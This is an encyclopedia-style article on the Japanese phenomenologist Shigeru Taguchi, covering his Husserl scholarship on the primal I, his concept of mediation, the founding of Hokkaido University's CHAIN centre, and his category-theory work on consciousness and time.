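# Shigeru Taguchi (田口茂): Husserl scholar and phenomenologist at Hokkaido University

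## Education, academic posts, books and the CHAIN centre

Shigeru Taguchi (田口茂) is a Japanese philosopher and a professor at Hokkaido University in Sapporo. He works in phenomenology, the philosophical study of how experience is structured for the person who has it. He became known in the field for a study of the "primal I" (Ur-Ich), a late and puzzling concept of Edmund Husserl's that refers to the I at its most basic, before it counts as one person among others. He later became director of CHAIN, Hokkaido University's Center for Human Nature, Artificial Intelligence, and Neuroscience, where philosophers work with brain scientists and AI researchers. His Hokkaido University staff profile, *TAGUCHI Shigeru*, also lists among his interests the modern Japanese philosophers Kitaro Nishida and Hajime Tanabe, and the enactive approach in cognitive science, which holds that a living being knows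 its world through its own bodily activity.

### Phenomenology and Husserl

Husserl (1859–1938), a German philosopher, founded phenomenology. He first developed the method in *Logical Investigations* (1900–01) and kept reworking his account of it in *Ideas I* (1913), the *Cartesian Meditations* (1931) and *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936). Someone looking at a cup has only its near side in view, yet sees a cup with a back and an inside, not a curved white patch. A physiologist can explain how light from the cup reaches the eye and what the nerves do next, while Husserl asked what experience must be like for a whole cup to appear in it. Answering that question means describing features that all experience has. *The Significance of Phenomenology Today*, a lecture summary from CHAIN, names intentionality (experience is always experience of something), temporality, corporeality and intersubjectivity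 (how one subject's experience relates to that of others).

Taguchi stresses that people miss such features because they are too obvious. The phenomenologist's job is to find words for them. Nobody looking at a cup wonders whether it has a back, so it takes effort to say where that certainty comes from.

Taguchi thinks phenomenology differs from introspection, though the two can sound alike, and he gave his reason in a report on Husserl's idea of reason, *現象学における「理性」概念の変容* (2010). Husserl was interested in "evidence" (Evidenz), the kind of insight in which a thing shows itself so plainly that one cannot deny it. Evidence in this sense is a standard for thinking, which a mere record of what one person happened to feel does not provide. Taguchi argues that the question of evidence is essential to phenomenology.

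### From Wuppertal to Sapporo

Taguchi traces his interest in philosophy to a childhood question about where the universe is. In a 2024 Hokkaido University interview, *Producing new knowledge through the intersection of disciplines*, he recalled that his friends had no idea and his parents told him to stop thinking about such things and study. In high school he chose the humanities and learned from a book about philosophy that his seemingly useless question was worth asking.

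The dates of his career come from *Shigeru Taguchi*, his entry in researchmap, a Japanese database of researchers. It lists two periods of study, from April 1991 to March 1993 and from April 1993 to September 2003, which fits a Japanese master's course followed by doctoral work. The University of Wuppertal, in Germany, awarded him his doctorate in November 2003 for the thesis on the primal I. Japanese grant records identify him by the researcher number 50287950, which distinguishes him from a chemist at Toyama who writes his name with the same characters.

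Taguchi held a first post from October 2005 to March 2007. His next, from April 2007 to March 2012, coincides with his years as associate professor in the Faculty of Education, Art and Science at Yamagata University, in northern Honshu. His work up to this point was textual scholarship. At Yamagata he held a three-year grant of 2.6 million yen to study how the concept of reason changes in Husserl and in Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher for whom other people's claims on us come before knowledge. For this project he studied unpublished manuscripts at the Husserl Archive in Cologne.

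That changed in 2010, when Taguchi began joint research with Piet Hut, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Hayato Saigo, a mathematician at the Nagahama Institute of Bio-Science and Technology. He reported the start of this work in his annual report on a new grant, *現象学的自我論の真理論的・理性論的含意* (on what Husserl's theory of the I implies for truth and reason). In 2011 he stayed at the Princeton institute to work with Hut. He has admitted that he doubted at first whether scientists would have any use for his work. He came to think that they wanted exactly the knowledge they lacked, and he has compared such collaboration to having an extra brain or two.

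Taguchi began a new post in April 2012, and by May 2013, when he filed the final report on the same grant (Taguchi, 2013), he was an associate professor in Hokkaido University's Graduate School of Letters. He held that rank throughout the next grant, which ran from 2013 to March 2016. His report on that grant, *Mediation-theoretical development of phenomenology*, lists Hut, Saigo and Naotsugu Tsuchiya of Monash University in Australia as collaborators. Researchmap has further entries beginning in April 2018, probably when he was promoted to professor, and in April 2019, when he began his current post in what has become the Faculty of Humanities and Human Sciences.

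By spring 2024, researchmap listed 76 papers and 112 presentations by Taguchi. His audience had also widened. On 3 June 2023 he gave the Nishida-Tanabe Memorial Lecture at Kyoto University, and three days later he was an invited speaker at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. His profile in Nichibunken's database of researchers in Japanese studies lists him as a member of a team that studied shamanism and divination in East Asia in 2020 and 2021.

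### Books

Taguchi wrote two of his main books for other philosophers and two for general readers. The edited volumes mostly bring Japanese work in phenomenology to readers of English.

- *Das Problem des "Ur-Ich" bei Edmund Husserl* (2006), from Springer, is the Wuppertal thesis in book form. It appeared as volume 178 of Phaenomenologica, a book series in phenomenology, and asks why the self is so close to itself that it is hard to see.
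- *フッサールにおける〈原自我〉の問題* (Hosei University Press, 2010) is the Japanese version, 361 pages long. Taguchi has said that preparing it confirmed for him that the primal I follows from Husserl's idea of evidence.
- *現象学という思考* ("The thinking that is phenomenology", Chikuma Shobo, 2014) is an introduction. Suzuki (2018), in a review of the book, describes it as written in plain words with everyday examples, for readers who may know nothing of phenomenology, and as built around the question of the obvious.
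- *〈現実〉とは何か* ("What is reality?", Chikuma Shobo, 2019), with Saigo, joins phenomenology to mathematics. Kitajima (2021), in *〈同じさ〉とは何か*, a review essay on what sameness is, sums up its subject as the general structure of nature and of human behaviour.
- *New Phenomenological Studies in Japan* (Springer, 2019), which Taguchi edited with Nicolas de Warren, contains his own chapter on the primal I, "Neither One Nor Many", as CHAIN's *Publications* records.
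- *Tetsugaku Companion to Phenomenology and Japanese Philosophy* (2019), also from Springer, has Andrea Altobrando as co-editor. "Tetsugaku" is the Japanese word for philosophy. Taguchi's chapter compares Husserl and Nishida on how one consciousness can meet another.

Two more collective volumes appeared, one from Springer in May 2017 and one from the Kyoto publisher Koyo Shobo in February 2021. In 2013 Taguchi was also one of several translators of Richard Bernstein's book on radical evil from Kant to Arendt.

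### How CHAIN came about

Taguchi described CHAIN's origins in a talk to research administrators, *人間知・脳・AI 研究教育センターにおける学際的教育研究の取り組み* (2021). In March 2017 the Graduate School of Letters began discussing a bid for the education ministry's programme for outstanding graduate schools, with the aim of training students across the humanities, brain science and AI. Early in 2018 the school gave up the bid, added a plan for a research centre, and instead sought money through the university's ordinary budget request to the government. The request succeeded in 2019, and the centre opened on 1 July that year as a facility for the whole university.

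Taguchi insists that the idea for CHAIN came from professors of letters. Their dean at the time, Fumihiko Yamamoto, led the project, and by Taguchi's account the younger staff got excited about it. The origin matters to him because he thinks a project that crosses the sciences and the humanities, and tries to see where society as a whole is heading, needs the ideals, findings and imagination of the humanities and social sciences. He said that at CHAIN a subject as abstract as philosophy takes something like the leading role. *Integrating wisdoms and exploring the frontiers* (2021), an article in the university magazine *Litterae Populi*, presents CHAIN as the only centre in Japan that specialises in this combination of fields, while Taguchi says it is probably the only one.

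The case for the centre starts from a change in who studies human beings. For thousands of years this was the work of philosophy, religion, literature and history. Then brain imaging, above all functional MRI, let researchers watch a living brain at work without opening the skull, and neuroscientists began to study consciousness, the self, social life and rational choice. Machine learning brought AI research to the same subjects. The centre's leaflet, CHAIN (2025), gives much the same history. Taguchi concludes that the humanities can no longer simply rely on their tradition. He hopes that humanities scholars, neuroscientists and AI researchers will work on one another's problems and so develop a new "human knowledge" (人間知), wider than the humanities have been.

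CHAIN has four research themes, consciousness, self, sociality and rationality, which are the same topics the neuroscientists had moved into. Taguchi defends these themes in his talk, though they look too abstract to organise a laboratory around. He does not believe in combining the sciences and the humanities for its own sake. If people from several disciplines all want to know what consciousness is, he argues, they will have to combine their methods whether or not anyone tells them to. A narrower or more practical theme would let each group do its part separately.

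Taguchi also discusses what philosophers contribute to research in his 2025 overview of the centre, *人間知×脳×AI研究教育センター（CHAIN）の概要*. He warns that the thinking behind an experiment can carry the bias of an old philosophy, which limits what researchers can learn from the results. A researcher who assumes that a mind sits inside a head and works out what other minds contain will design a different study from one who thinks that people begin by overlaying their own bodies on those of others. Taguchi holds the second view, and he and colleagues at CHAIN have tested a version of it with AI agents.

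The centre was still small at the time of the 2021 talk, with three full-time academic staff, two more due to join, and two postdoctoral researchers. Another 25 professors and lecturers from other parts of the university gave it some of their time. A partner centre had an MRI scanner reserved for experiments, and the university had a dual MEG, a device that measures the magnetic fields of two brains at once. Taguchi believed it was the only one in the world. Animal facilities and robotics laboratories were within walking distance.

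### The graduate programme

CHAIN's original purpose was teaching, and its graduate programme opened in July 2020, a little late because of the coronavirus pandemic. The plan was to admit 20 students a year from any graduate school in the university. Students stay enrolled in their own department, take their degree there, and receive a separate certificate from CHAIN. The full course lasts five years, from the start of a master's degree to the end of a doctorate, though doctoral students can finish it in three.

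Students begin with coursework chosen to fill the gaps in their knowledge. A literature student might take Bayesian modelling and deep learning, and an information science student might take neuroscience and philosophy. All students also attend summer and winter schools, where they debate with invited researchers and make the contacts they will need for the last stage. In that stage, they spend a period in another laboratory, at an institute abroad or in a company.

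Enrolment soon exceeded the plan. Taguchi reports 24 students in 2020, 39 in 2021, 66 in 2022 and 106 in 2023, so at least 40 must have joined that year, twice the intended number. Of the 106, 57 came from the humanities and social sciences and 49 from the sciences, a more even split than one might expect from a programme with AI in its name. His research figures, which include 3,623 attendances at seminars and symposia and four papers among the most cited 10%, are harder to judge. They come from a presentation meant to recruit students and partners, and they are little evidence of whether the disciplines have changed one another.

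Taguchi also defended such training on practical grounds in the 2024 interview. He said that as AI enters daily life, employers will need people who can foresee the conflicts it may cause between machines and their users, which takes more than technical skill. In February 2024 he described the centre's teaching to an education ministry task force on careers for people with doctorates.

### AI as a mirror

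The centre's unifying idea is that AI can serve as a mirror in which humans understand themselves. Taguchi means a loop in which engineers build a human trait into a machine, the machine's behaviour shows what that trait may be good for, and the better understanding of humans suggests the next machine.

His favourite example is boredom. Designers of AI agents often build in curiosity, or "intrinsic motivation", which gives an agent a reason to explore beyond the reward for its task. By 2021 this was an established way to improve performance. Yu, Chang and Kanai extended this idea in a 2019 paper on agents that can be bored, which Taguchi cites and links to Araya, a Japanese AI start-up. In a virtual environment, these agents turn to something else after enough repetitions, so they explore more efficiently than agents that cannot be bored, which tend to repeat the same behaviour.

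Taguchi suggests that if boredom makes for a better explorer, humans may have survived and developed as they did partly because they could be bored. He points out that we nonetheless criticise people who lose interest quickly.

He offers this as speculation, and it should be treated that way. The agent does better because its designers gave it a mechanism that turns it away from what it has done many times. Its success shows that such a mechanism can be useful, but showing that evolution kept human boredom for the same reason would take evidence about humans and other animals. A phenomenologist also has particular reason to care that human boredom is an experience, in which time drags, while the agent's "boredom" is a name for an effect on behaviour. The two may be closely related, but the agent's success cannot settle that. Still, the example serves Taguchi's purpose of making a familiar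 trait look strange enough to question.

His other example, AI, has changed with the technology. In the 2021 talk he observed that the machines of the time beat humans at many single tasks but that none could handle all kinds of tasks, as humans can, and he asked why humans can. In spring 2025 he was telling students about a new study in which people chatting by text judged GPT-4.5, playing a persona, to be the human 73% of the time. He still saw a gap between AI and humans' general ability, but he now looked for part of the explanation in the body, since abilities that had seemed purely mental turn out to depend on having a body more than researchers had thought. His method still works, because whenever machines gain a skill, he can ask what humans can do that machines still can't, but what the comparison shows about humans at any given time is provisional.

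### Posts and work in 2025 and 2026

Hokkaido University has made CHAIN a permanent centre. Taguchi signed the 2025 overview as its director, which is the latest record of him in that post, and in August 2026 he was still professor in the university's Laboratory of Philosophy and Ethics. In September 2026 the neuroscientist Masatoshi Yoshida, who works with Taguchi on the enactive approach, posted online the slides for the first lecture of the centre's 2026 graduate course on the brain and AI.

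An international workshop at CHAIN in 2025 on moral and legal questions about artificial agents seems to reflect a newer side of Taguchi's interests. He had led a short project on the subject in 2020–21. Two grants from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science support his research from April 2023 to March 2028.

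## The primal I, the obvious and mediation

### The primal I

Taguchi's first book deals with a difficulty Husserl met late in life. Each person is a small part of the world, yet the whole world, including other people, appears to each person in his or her own experience. Suppose one of four friends at dinner counts the people at the table and gets four, including herself. All four appear in her experience, but she hasn't counted that experience. It would be odd to call it a fifth guest, and just as odd to say it is simply the fourth, since the fourth guest is one of the people who appear in it.

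Husserl's own method led him to the problem, which he called the paradox of human subjectivity. The method begins with the epoché, in which the phenomenologist stops relying on the ordinary belief that the world exists, without denying it, and attends to how the world appears. Everything then counts as something that appears to subjects. But subjects are human beings, and human beings are part of the world, so a part of the world seems to give the whole world its sense, including itself. Takuya Nakamura's *フッサール『危機』における原自我*, a study of the primal I in *The Crisis of European Sciences*, traces Husserl's solution.

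Husserl first held that the world is a world for everyone, and that the community of all subjects gives it that sense. He then decided that he had gone too fast, because anyone who starts from a community of subjects has already taken a place in it as one member, and has skipped the I who is carrying out the epoché. Husserl called this I the Ur-Ich, or primal I. He wrote that it can never lose its uniqueness or its "personal indeclinability", a grammatical image meaning that it doesn't belong in a series with "you" and "she", as "I" ordinarily does. Yet he added that the primal I makes itself declinable, by its own achievement, and so comes to count as one I among others. He compared this with memory. Someone who remembers yesterday's walk gives a place in her present experience to the I who was walking then, which is the same person but not her present I. Empathy, on his view, goes further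 and gives a place to an I who is someone else.

Taguchi's interpretation relies heavily on one term, "primal I". Nakamura points out that, apart from a section title, the term occurs only once in the *Crisis*, although Husserl had used it in manuscripts on time since the late 1910s. According to Taguchi in *Neither One Nor Many*, his 2006 study was still the only monograph on the subject in 2019.

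Taguchi starts from Husserl's claim that the primal I cannot be put in the plural. He takes this to mean that counting does not apply to it, so it is neither one of many egos nor a single ego that contains them all. This separates his reading from solipsism, which still counts minds when it holds that only one exists. In his encyclopedia entry "Ur-Ich in Husserl" (2023), Taguchi calls it an apparent misunderstanding to read the primal I as an ego that creates the others out of itself, or as a metaphysical ego above all persons. He also finds Husserl's talk of the philosopher's unique "solitude" misleading, presumably because being alone implies that others could have been present. The German idealist Friedrich Schelling had already said that the I is neither one nor many in the empirical sense, but unlike Taguchi, he gave it an absolute unity of a higher kind.

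By "primal I" Taguchi means the plain fact of being I, without which nobody could experience being with others. He argues that there is nothing extraordinary about it, since natural languages show the same "neither one nor many" character. The word "here" is a useful comparison. A map can show any number of places, but none of them is "here" until someone adds an arrow, even though the person reading the map is already somewhere without it.

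In *Non-contextual self* (2018) Taguchi says that individuals can appear only in some context, as this guest and not that one, whereas one sort of experience fits into no context at all. His names for this experience have changed. In 2011 he distinguished "primal first-personhood" from a "modified" kind, but in *Extreme obviousness and the "zero-person" perspective* (2019) he denies that the primal I is a first-person perspective at all. He thinks that starting from "zero" lets us understand how our own first-person experience is relative, and how it relates to other people's and to the third-person view. The diner can treat her view as one of four because she did not have to begin by labelling it "mine, as opposed to yours". This account concerns how her experience comes to have room for views other than her own, and doesn't prove that the other three have minds.

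### What other Husserl scholars made of it

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi objected in 2015 that Taguchi's book ignores the link between the primal I and "primal consciousness", roughly the awareness people have of their own experience before they reflect on it. Taguchi replied in a note to *Neither One Nor Many* that there is a link, but that he wants to keep the two problems apart because Husserl analysed primal consciousness without regard to other people and introduced the primal I to explain how there can be a community of subjects. Taguchi limits this claim to the works that Husserl officially published. But Husserl's most extensive discussions of the primal I are in late manuscripts on time, and Taguchi himself, in an encyclopedia entry, names the flow of time as one of the two main contexts in which the primal I appears. Zahavi's objection applies more strongly to these manuscripts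 than to the *Crisis*.

Alexandr Pogonyailo's long review of the book in the Russian journal *Horizon* (2017) focused on how Taguchi clarifies the notion and on what he means by the self's "nearness", the closeness that makes it hard to see.

Nakamura's study, though not a review of Taguchi, shows where someone could disagree with him. Eugen Fink, Husserl's last assistant, thought that the primal I comes before the split between self and other, as a common ground from which separate egos arise. Nakamura replies that such a ground could hardly be called an I. He cites Husserl's comment on Fink's work, in which Husserl defended the individual philosophising subject against Fink's "absolute spirit" prior to all individuals. On Nakamura's reading, the primal I never loses its individuality, and it makes every other I an I.

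Taguchi agrees with Nakamura against Fink that there is no super-ego above persons. But he also describes the primal I as a "non-individual self", which Nakamura would not accept. They disagree partly over the word "individual". Husserl's passage about an I that has no plural supports Taguchi if the word means one item in a collection, but supports Nakamura if it means something irreplaceable. Taguchi's formula is useful for ruling out mistaken views of the primal I, but less useful for explaining why this I should still be *mine*.

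### The obvious

Taguchi says that the primal I seems strange only because it is too obvious to face in daily life. He holds that the obvious is the subject of phenomenology as a whole, and he cites in support Husserl's remark in *Logical Investigations* that one could define philosophy as the science of trivialities. Taguchi notes that Husserl said almost the same in lectures of 1922–23, well after changing his method.

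The obvious in this sense (das Selbstverständliche, 自明なもの) is always in plain view, whereas something unconscious, such as an unconscious wish, is hidden from the person who has it. Asking about the obvious does not mean doubting it. Husserl asked how to make our naive certainty of the world comprehensible, not whether the world is really there.

It is harder to tell the obvious from a prejudice, and Taguchi does not always distinguish them. In his Hokkaido University profile, he speaks of both structures of experience that go unnoticed and preconceptions that philosophy can shake. The two call for different treatment. The certainty that a cup has a back is part of seeing a cup at all, so nobody could drop it. In his chapter on Husserl and Nishida, Taguchi attacks a mistaken assumption that people can give up, the picture of consciousness as a capsule with a boundary. He points out that nobody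 has ever come across the edge of their own consciousness.

Noticing what is obvious takes a method because, as Taguchi describes it, everyday life has an automatic system for concealing itself, which we have to outfox. According to Suzuki's review of the 2014 introduction, Taguchi presents Husserl's "phenomenological reduction" as a way to stay aware that questioning the obvious is unnatural, so that the thinker doesn't slip back into taking it for granted. Textbooks tend to make the reduction sound like a technical operation on consciousness.

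The book then applies this to an ordinary certainty, that a thing is a thing. As a person walks round a chair, her views of it change in step with her movements. If they changed in the same way while she stood still, she would see the chair turning. The unity of the chair takes shape within this pattern of views and bodily movement. Husserl called this process "constitution". Suzuki praises Taguchi for clearing up a common misunderstanding of it, that a mind exists beforehand and assembles the chair from the views it collects.

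Taguchi handles essences in the same way. Husserl's claim that people can "intuit" the essence of red has struck many readers as mystical. In the book, Taguchi compares this essence to a hub airport, through which any city it serves connects to any other. The hub isn't the sum of those cities, but it wouldn't be a hub without them. Likewise, the essence of red is the point through which endlessly many red things connect, so we neither build it up from examples nor possess it before we meet any.

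Suzuki calls the book a travelogue, not a guidebook. He says guidebooks to phenomenology produce tourists who visit the listed sights and come home with the same photographs, and that many misunderstandings of phenomenology began this way. Taguchi skips the history and lets the reader watch him think. Suzuki approves of this without reservation, in a journal published by Hokkaido University's own philosophical society. A less friendly reader might have asked how people who follow only Taguchi's thinking can tell when he makes a mistake. According to Suzuki, Taguchi's answer in the book is that phenomenology has no prophets, and all readers can check the matter for themselves. This works well for the chair but less well for the primal I, because trained readers of Husserl have checked and still disagree.

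### Mediation

Suzuki noticed that Taguchi keeps returning to the words "relation", "correlation" and "mediation" (媒介) in his explanations. Mediation has become the centre of Taguchi's own philosophy, and he takes the concept from Hajime Tanabe (1885–1962).

Tanabe and his older colleague Kitaro Nishida (1870–1945) were the leading figures of the Kyoto School, which combined European philosophy with Buddhist thought. Nishida started from "pure experience", experience before anyone divides it into a subject and an object, and later developed the idea of *basho*, the "place" in which both appear. Taguchi compares these ideas with the primal I and suggests that we may need such seemingly bizarre ideas to understand self and others. Tanabe, who had studied with Husserl in Freiburg, held that nothing exists without mediation.

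In a 2022 chapter on Tanabe, Taguchi explains Tanabe's concept of mediation with the phrase "connecting by cutting" (切ることによって繋ぐ). A border, for example, separates two countries but also makes them neighbours, and they could not be neighbours without it. The two sides stay independent, and their difference is part of the relation. Mediation in this sense is neither a go-between that links two finished things nor a process that merges them. Taguchi hopes the concept can also help with political, cultural and religious conflict by letting people see an opposition as a kind of connection without first having to smooth it over.

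Stone and Morisato (2019), introducing a journal issue on mediation, raise the natural objection that the idea seems at odds with phenomenology, since Husserl wanted to return to the world just as it is given, in its most "immediate" state. Taguchi had already worked on an answer through Husserl's concept of evidence. He returned to that topic because he thought his 2006 book had not made clear how evidence connects with the I. Critics complained that Husserl's evidence ends inquiry, since there is nothing left to ask once a thing is evident. In *Implications of the Phenomenological Egology for the Theory of Truth and Reason* (2013), Taguchi reports that reading Tanabe showed him another possibility. Seeing a chair plainly also means expecting its other sides, so evidence leads experience onward, and what looks immediate already acts as a medium.

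In *Mediation-based phenomenology*, Taguchi (2019) extends this to phenomenology as a whole. He argues that Husserl's "things themselves", which the epoché is supposed to reveal, are particular occurrences of mediation, not material objects or merely subjective experiences. He defines mediation as a differentiating and a connecting that cannot be separated from each other. He then rethinks the concept of a phenomenon along these lines and applies the result to intentionality, time and intersubjectivity.

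If seeing a chair is mediation, the same event distinguishes the seer from the chair and connects them, so the mind has no gap to cross. The usual puzzle about intentionality, how a mind gets from its own contents to a chair outside, assumes that mind and chair were separate to begin with.

Time has the same structure. Someone listening to a melody hears each note as distinct from the previous one, but would hear no melody if the previous note vanished from awareness. The passing of a note both separates it from the present note and links the two. Taguchi and colleagues later gave this structure a mathematical form.

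The break between people seems the deepest, because nobody can feel a friend's toothache. For Taguchi this break is itself a form of mediation, because if I could feel the pain directly, it would be mine and there would be no friend to meet. His 2014 book makes a similar point about what Husserl called "pairing", in which one person's body and another's appear as two of a kind. Suzuki stresses that in Taguchi's account the pair comes first and the two bodies are inseparable parts of it.

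### Does mediation explain anything?

A sceptic will say that all this only redescribes perception, time and other people with a new word. Tanabe's thesis that everything is mediation strengthens this objection, because if it is true, we learn nothing specific about seeing when we call it mediation.

Taguchi argues that the concept of mediation helps us keep thinking where we usually get stuck. In the Tanabe chapter, he says that it turns a division into a connection that we can analyse. His boldest attempt to use it is in "How to Become Conscious of Consciousness" (2023), which addresses the "hard problem" of why physical processes should come with any experience at all. He thinks that consciousness is hard to understand because we treat it as a thing that stands on its own, when we form the concept of consciousness only by contrast with sleep, fainting and anaesthesia, or with the minds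 of others, which we cannot access directly. Consciousness also comes before reflection on it, but we discover this only by reflecting. He proposes replacing the one hard problem with many specific mediations that phenomenologists can explore.

This changes the question more than it answers it. Taguchi explains how people arrive at the concept of experience, but that leaves open why brain activity comes with experience. He could reply that the original question depends on the capsule picture, and that may be right, but he would need to show that no part of the question remains without that picture.

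Taguchi's work on sameness gives a better idea of what the concept can do. He defines sameness as "nulled difference". People see a thing as the same when something in their experience counteracts certain differences. He appeals to findings on the small movements the eye makes while fixed on a point, on the vision of toads, and on neural adaptation, in which nerve cells respond less and less to a constant stimulus. These findings fit the idea that perception needs difference, but they don't establish that sameness is only cancelled difference, which is a philosophical interpretation of them. Here, at least, the idea has consequences that an experimenter could look for.

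Of the three test cases, the concept works best for intentionality, where it removes a puzzle by removing the assumption behind it. It works least well for the case of other people, because it describes what happens when someone meets a friend but doesn't help tell the friend from a waxwork. Taguchi later had to face this kind of question about machines.

### Consciousness between body and world

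In a later talk, *The Mediated-Mediating Nature of Consciousness*, Taguchi connects these ideas to the enactive approach. He says that both the body and the world mediate consciousness, and that consciousness connects the two and keeps them distinct. We call consciousness the "self" when we consider it as anchored in one body. But the world also mediates consciousness, and so opens it to the infinite universe.

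Someone looking at the night sky sees a great deal of the universe, but from one hillside and with one pair of eyes. Taguchi calls this a "twisted loop". Consciousness mirrors the universe, and the mirroring is itself a particular, irreplaceable fact, here and now. He links the loop to Nishida's idea of "contradictory self-identity", a unity whose poles remain opposed.

This is again Husserl's paradox that the whole world appears in one part of the world. Taguchi's 2006 book approached it through an I too near to notice, but the talk approaches it through a living body, so people who study bodies can work on the problem too. For Taguchi, to say that consciousness exists is to say that such a loop is in place. An anaesthetist would want to know what has to happen in a patient's brain for the loop to fail and then form again, which phenomenology cannot find out on its own.

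## Joint work with mathematicians, neuroscientists and AI researchers

Piet Hut, the physicist Taguchi joined at Princeton in 2011, is known for a fast way of computing how large numbers of stars pull on one another, and has long been interested in Husserl. He helped start the joint work, but he is not an author of any of the papers below, so any further contribution is hard to trace.

The mathematician Hayato Saigo contributed category theory, which describes things through the relations between them. In a talk listed by World Wide (2021), a site for online seminars, he gave consciousness researchers three reasons to care about it: everything is relational, everything is relation, and relation is everything. In the 2024 interview with Hokkaido University, Taguchi said that he and Saigo had worked together for about 15 years, and that they also use category theory to express what makes an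 organism autonomous. The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya contributed a theory of consciousness that makes claims about brains. At the end of the 2013–16 grant, Taguchi reported that he had applied his results on mediation to the joint research.

### A test for integrated information theory

In 2016 Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo published a paper in *Neuroscience Research* on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which a system has only if its physical parts work as a whole, and measures it with a quantity called phi. A camera chip with a million light sensors takes in plenty of information, but the chip as a whole has no integrated information because each sensor works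 alone and would do the same thing if the chip were cut into a million pieces. Cutting up a brain would change what nearly all of its parts do.

The theory also says that the structure of the integrated information is the structure of the experience. Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, explain that the 2016 paper proposed breaking this claim into three tasks: describing the structure of experience as a category, doing the same for the structure of the information, and finding out how similar the two categories are.

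A category is any collection of objects and arrows (morphisms) between them that obeys a few rules. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow, as a flight from Sapporo to Tokyo and another from Tokyo to Paris make a trip from Sapporo to Paris. In a longer chain, it makes no difference which pair one joins first. Every object also has an identity arrow, which runs from the object to itself and changes nothing when composed with other arrows.

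Tsuchiya and Saigo's example has three objects, the experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine. An arrow runs from one to another if their colours are nearly indistinguishable. One would then build a second category from the patterns of integrated information in the viewer's brain and look for a functor, a map that takes objects to objects and arrows to arrows and respects composition. But a functor is too easy to find, because one could map every experience to the same brain pattern without breaking any rule. Tsuchiya and Saigo therefore say the comparison will need a stricter kind of sameness, in which each category can be recovered from the other, up to differences that don't matter to its structure. A 2017 lecture slide from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) gives the 2016 paper's prediction in this strict form, that patterns of integrated information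 should be isomorphic to the contents of consciousness. It would count against the theory if people's judgments of similarity had a different structure from the patterns in their brains.

This approach suits Taguchi, who had compared the essence of red to a hub airport, which is defined by its connections. In category theory, the Yoneda lemma similarly implies that an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism. So a scientist who can't say what red is like in itself could still identify it by its relations to other colours.

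The example doesn't form a category, because its arrows mean "nearly indistinguishable" and that relation doesn't compose. Tsuchiya and Saigo say that if the sunset resembles the crayon and the crayon resembles the wine, then the sunset resembles the wine. But a row of paint chips can run from red to orange in steps too small to see, so that neighbours are nearly indistinguishable and the two ends are obviously different. Tsuchiya and Saigo know about this problem and refer readers to a more elaborate framework in which similarity comes in degrees.

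Bîclea, a master's student in Bucharest, raises a different difficulty in *Phenomenal Holism and Qualia Categories* (2022). Bîclea argues that nobody has shown that we can separate the redness of a sunset from the rest of the experience, including its warmth and the blue of the sky, and compare it with the redness of a crayon in a pencil case. In familiar illusions, the same colour looks different against a different background. The Yoneda lemma doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns relations between the objects of a category, and Bîclea doubts that single colours can be objects at all. Tsuchiya and Saigo could take whole scenes as their objects instead, but then hardly any object would occur twice, and an experimenter would struggle to find the structure.

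Even a perfect match would not explain why the brain's activity comes with experience. Robert Prentner, in *Category theory in consciousness science* (2024), treats the approach as a "correlational project" and says it most needs a better account of the structure of experience itself. Taguchi's role was to provide that account. Tsuchiya and Saigo have done most of the later work on the proposal without him, while he and Saigo turned to questions closer to phenomenology.

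They first did so at length in their 2019 book *〈現実〉とは何か*, which uses mathematics and philosophy together to try to change how readers see the world. Kitajima's review essay discusses the book's treatment of sameness, a topic to which category theory has much to contribute. The letters a to e and the numbers 1 to 5 have no members in common, but they are the same in the sense that a mathematician can pair them off and undo the pairing without loss. Tsuchiya and Saigo point out that the number five itself comes from treating such collections as equivalent. This is close to Taguchi's own account of sameness as "nulled difference".

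### The monoid-now

Taguchi and Saigo (2023), in *The monoid-now*, applied category theory to what Husserl in his late manuscripts called the "standing-streaming present". People experience everything now, even the memory of yesterday's walk, so in one sense the now stands still. But each now also gives way to the next. Taguchi and Saigo argue that the now can't be a single unchanging form with different contents passing through it, because a past moment keeps the sense of having been a now, and with only one form we couldn't tell the former now from the coming one.

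Taguchi and Saigo propose that the present has the structure of a monoid, which is a category with a single object. All its arrows leave that object and return to it, so any two compose. The object represents the now that stands, and the arrows represent the streaming, since every process in time runs "from now to now". Many different arrows can run from the object to itself. They say this may sound odd because we tend to think that a relation is nothing more than the two things it relates.

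The natural numbers under addition are a simple case. Each number is an arrow, and composing two arrows means adding them, so 2 followed by 3 is 5. The number 0 is the identity arrow, which one can identify with the single object. If 3 stands for three beats of a melody going by, the arrow starts and ends in the now, and so does 5.

People ordinarily talk about time, by contrast, as a row of moments, one of which is the present. Taguchi and Saigo derive this view from the monoid with a standard construction, the coslice category. Its objects are the arrows that leave the monoid's single object. An arrow from f to g in the new category is an arrow h of the monoid such that f followed by h equals g.

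For the numbers this means that an arrow from m to n is a number k with m + k = n. There is such a k exactly when m is not greater than n, and then there is only one. So there is one arrow from 2 to 5, namely 3, and none from 5 to 2. The numbers have become a row of separate moments with a direction:

0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → …

The original monoid had only one object, with nothing before or after it. In the coslice, 0 has exactly one arrow to each moment, and Taguchi and Saigo interpret such an object as the actual present, now seen as one moment among many. They connect this with Husserl's claim that the living present is the source of every other kind of time.

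In this example, however, 0 is at the end of the row, so the actual present has other moments on only one side and cannot have both a past and a future. Including the negative numbers makes things worse. Any number can then be reached from any other by addition, so there are arrows both ways between all moments, and the coslice no longer separates earlier from later or singles out the present.

Taguchi and Saigo say that composition lets the standing present preserve its many pasts, but addition also loses information about the past, since 2 + 3 and 4 + 1 both give 5. A monoid of note sequences would preserve the past better, since "do, re" followed by "mi" gives "do, re, mi". Its coslice, however, is a tree that branches at every step into all the notes that could come next, and an actual melody is just one path through it. A tree might represent an open future well, but Taguchi and Saigo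 don't say which monoid time is, and the resulting timeline depends heavily on that choice.

They consider the objection that each present is a different present, in which case time has many objects and isn't a monoid. They reply that we see presents as different only after we step back and set them side by side, as if they were laid out in space. This is the coslice view, which is legitimate but derives from the more basic one. They add that if time consisted of separate presents, it would be hard to explain how they join into a single time, and if there were only one static present, there would be no time.

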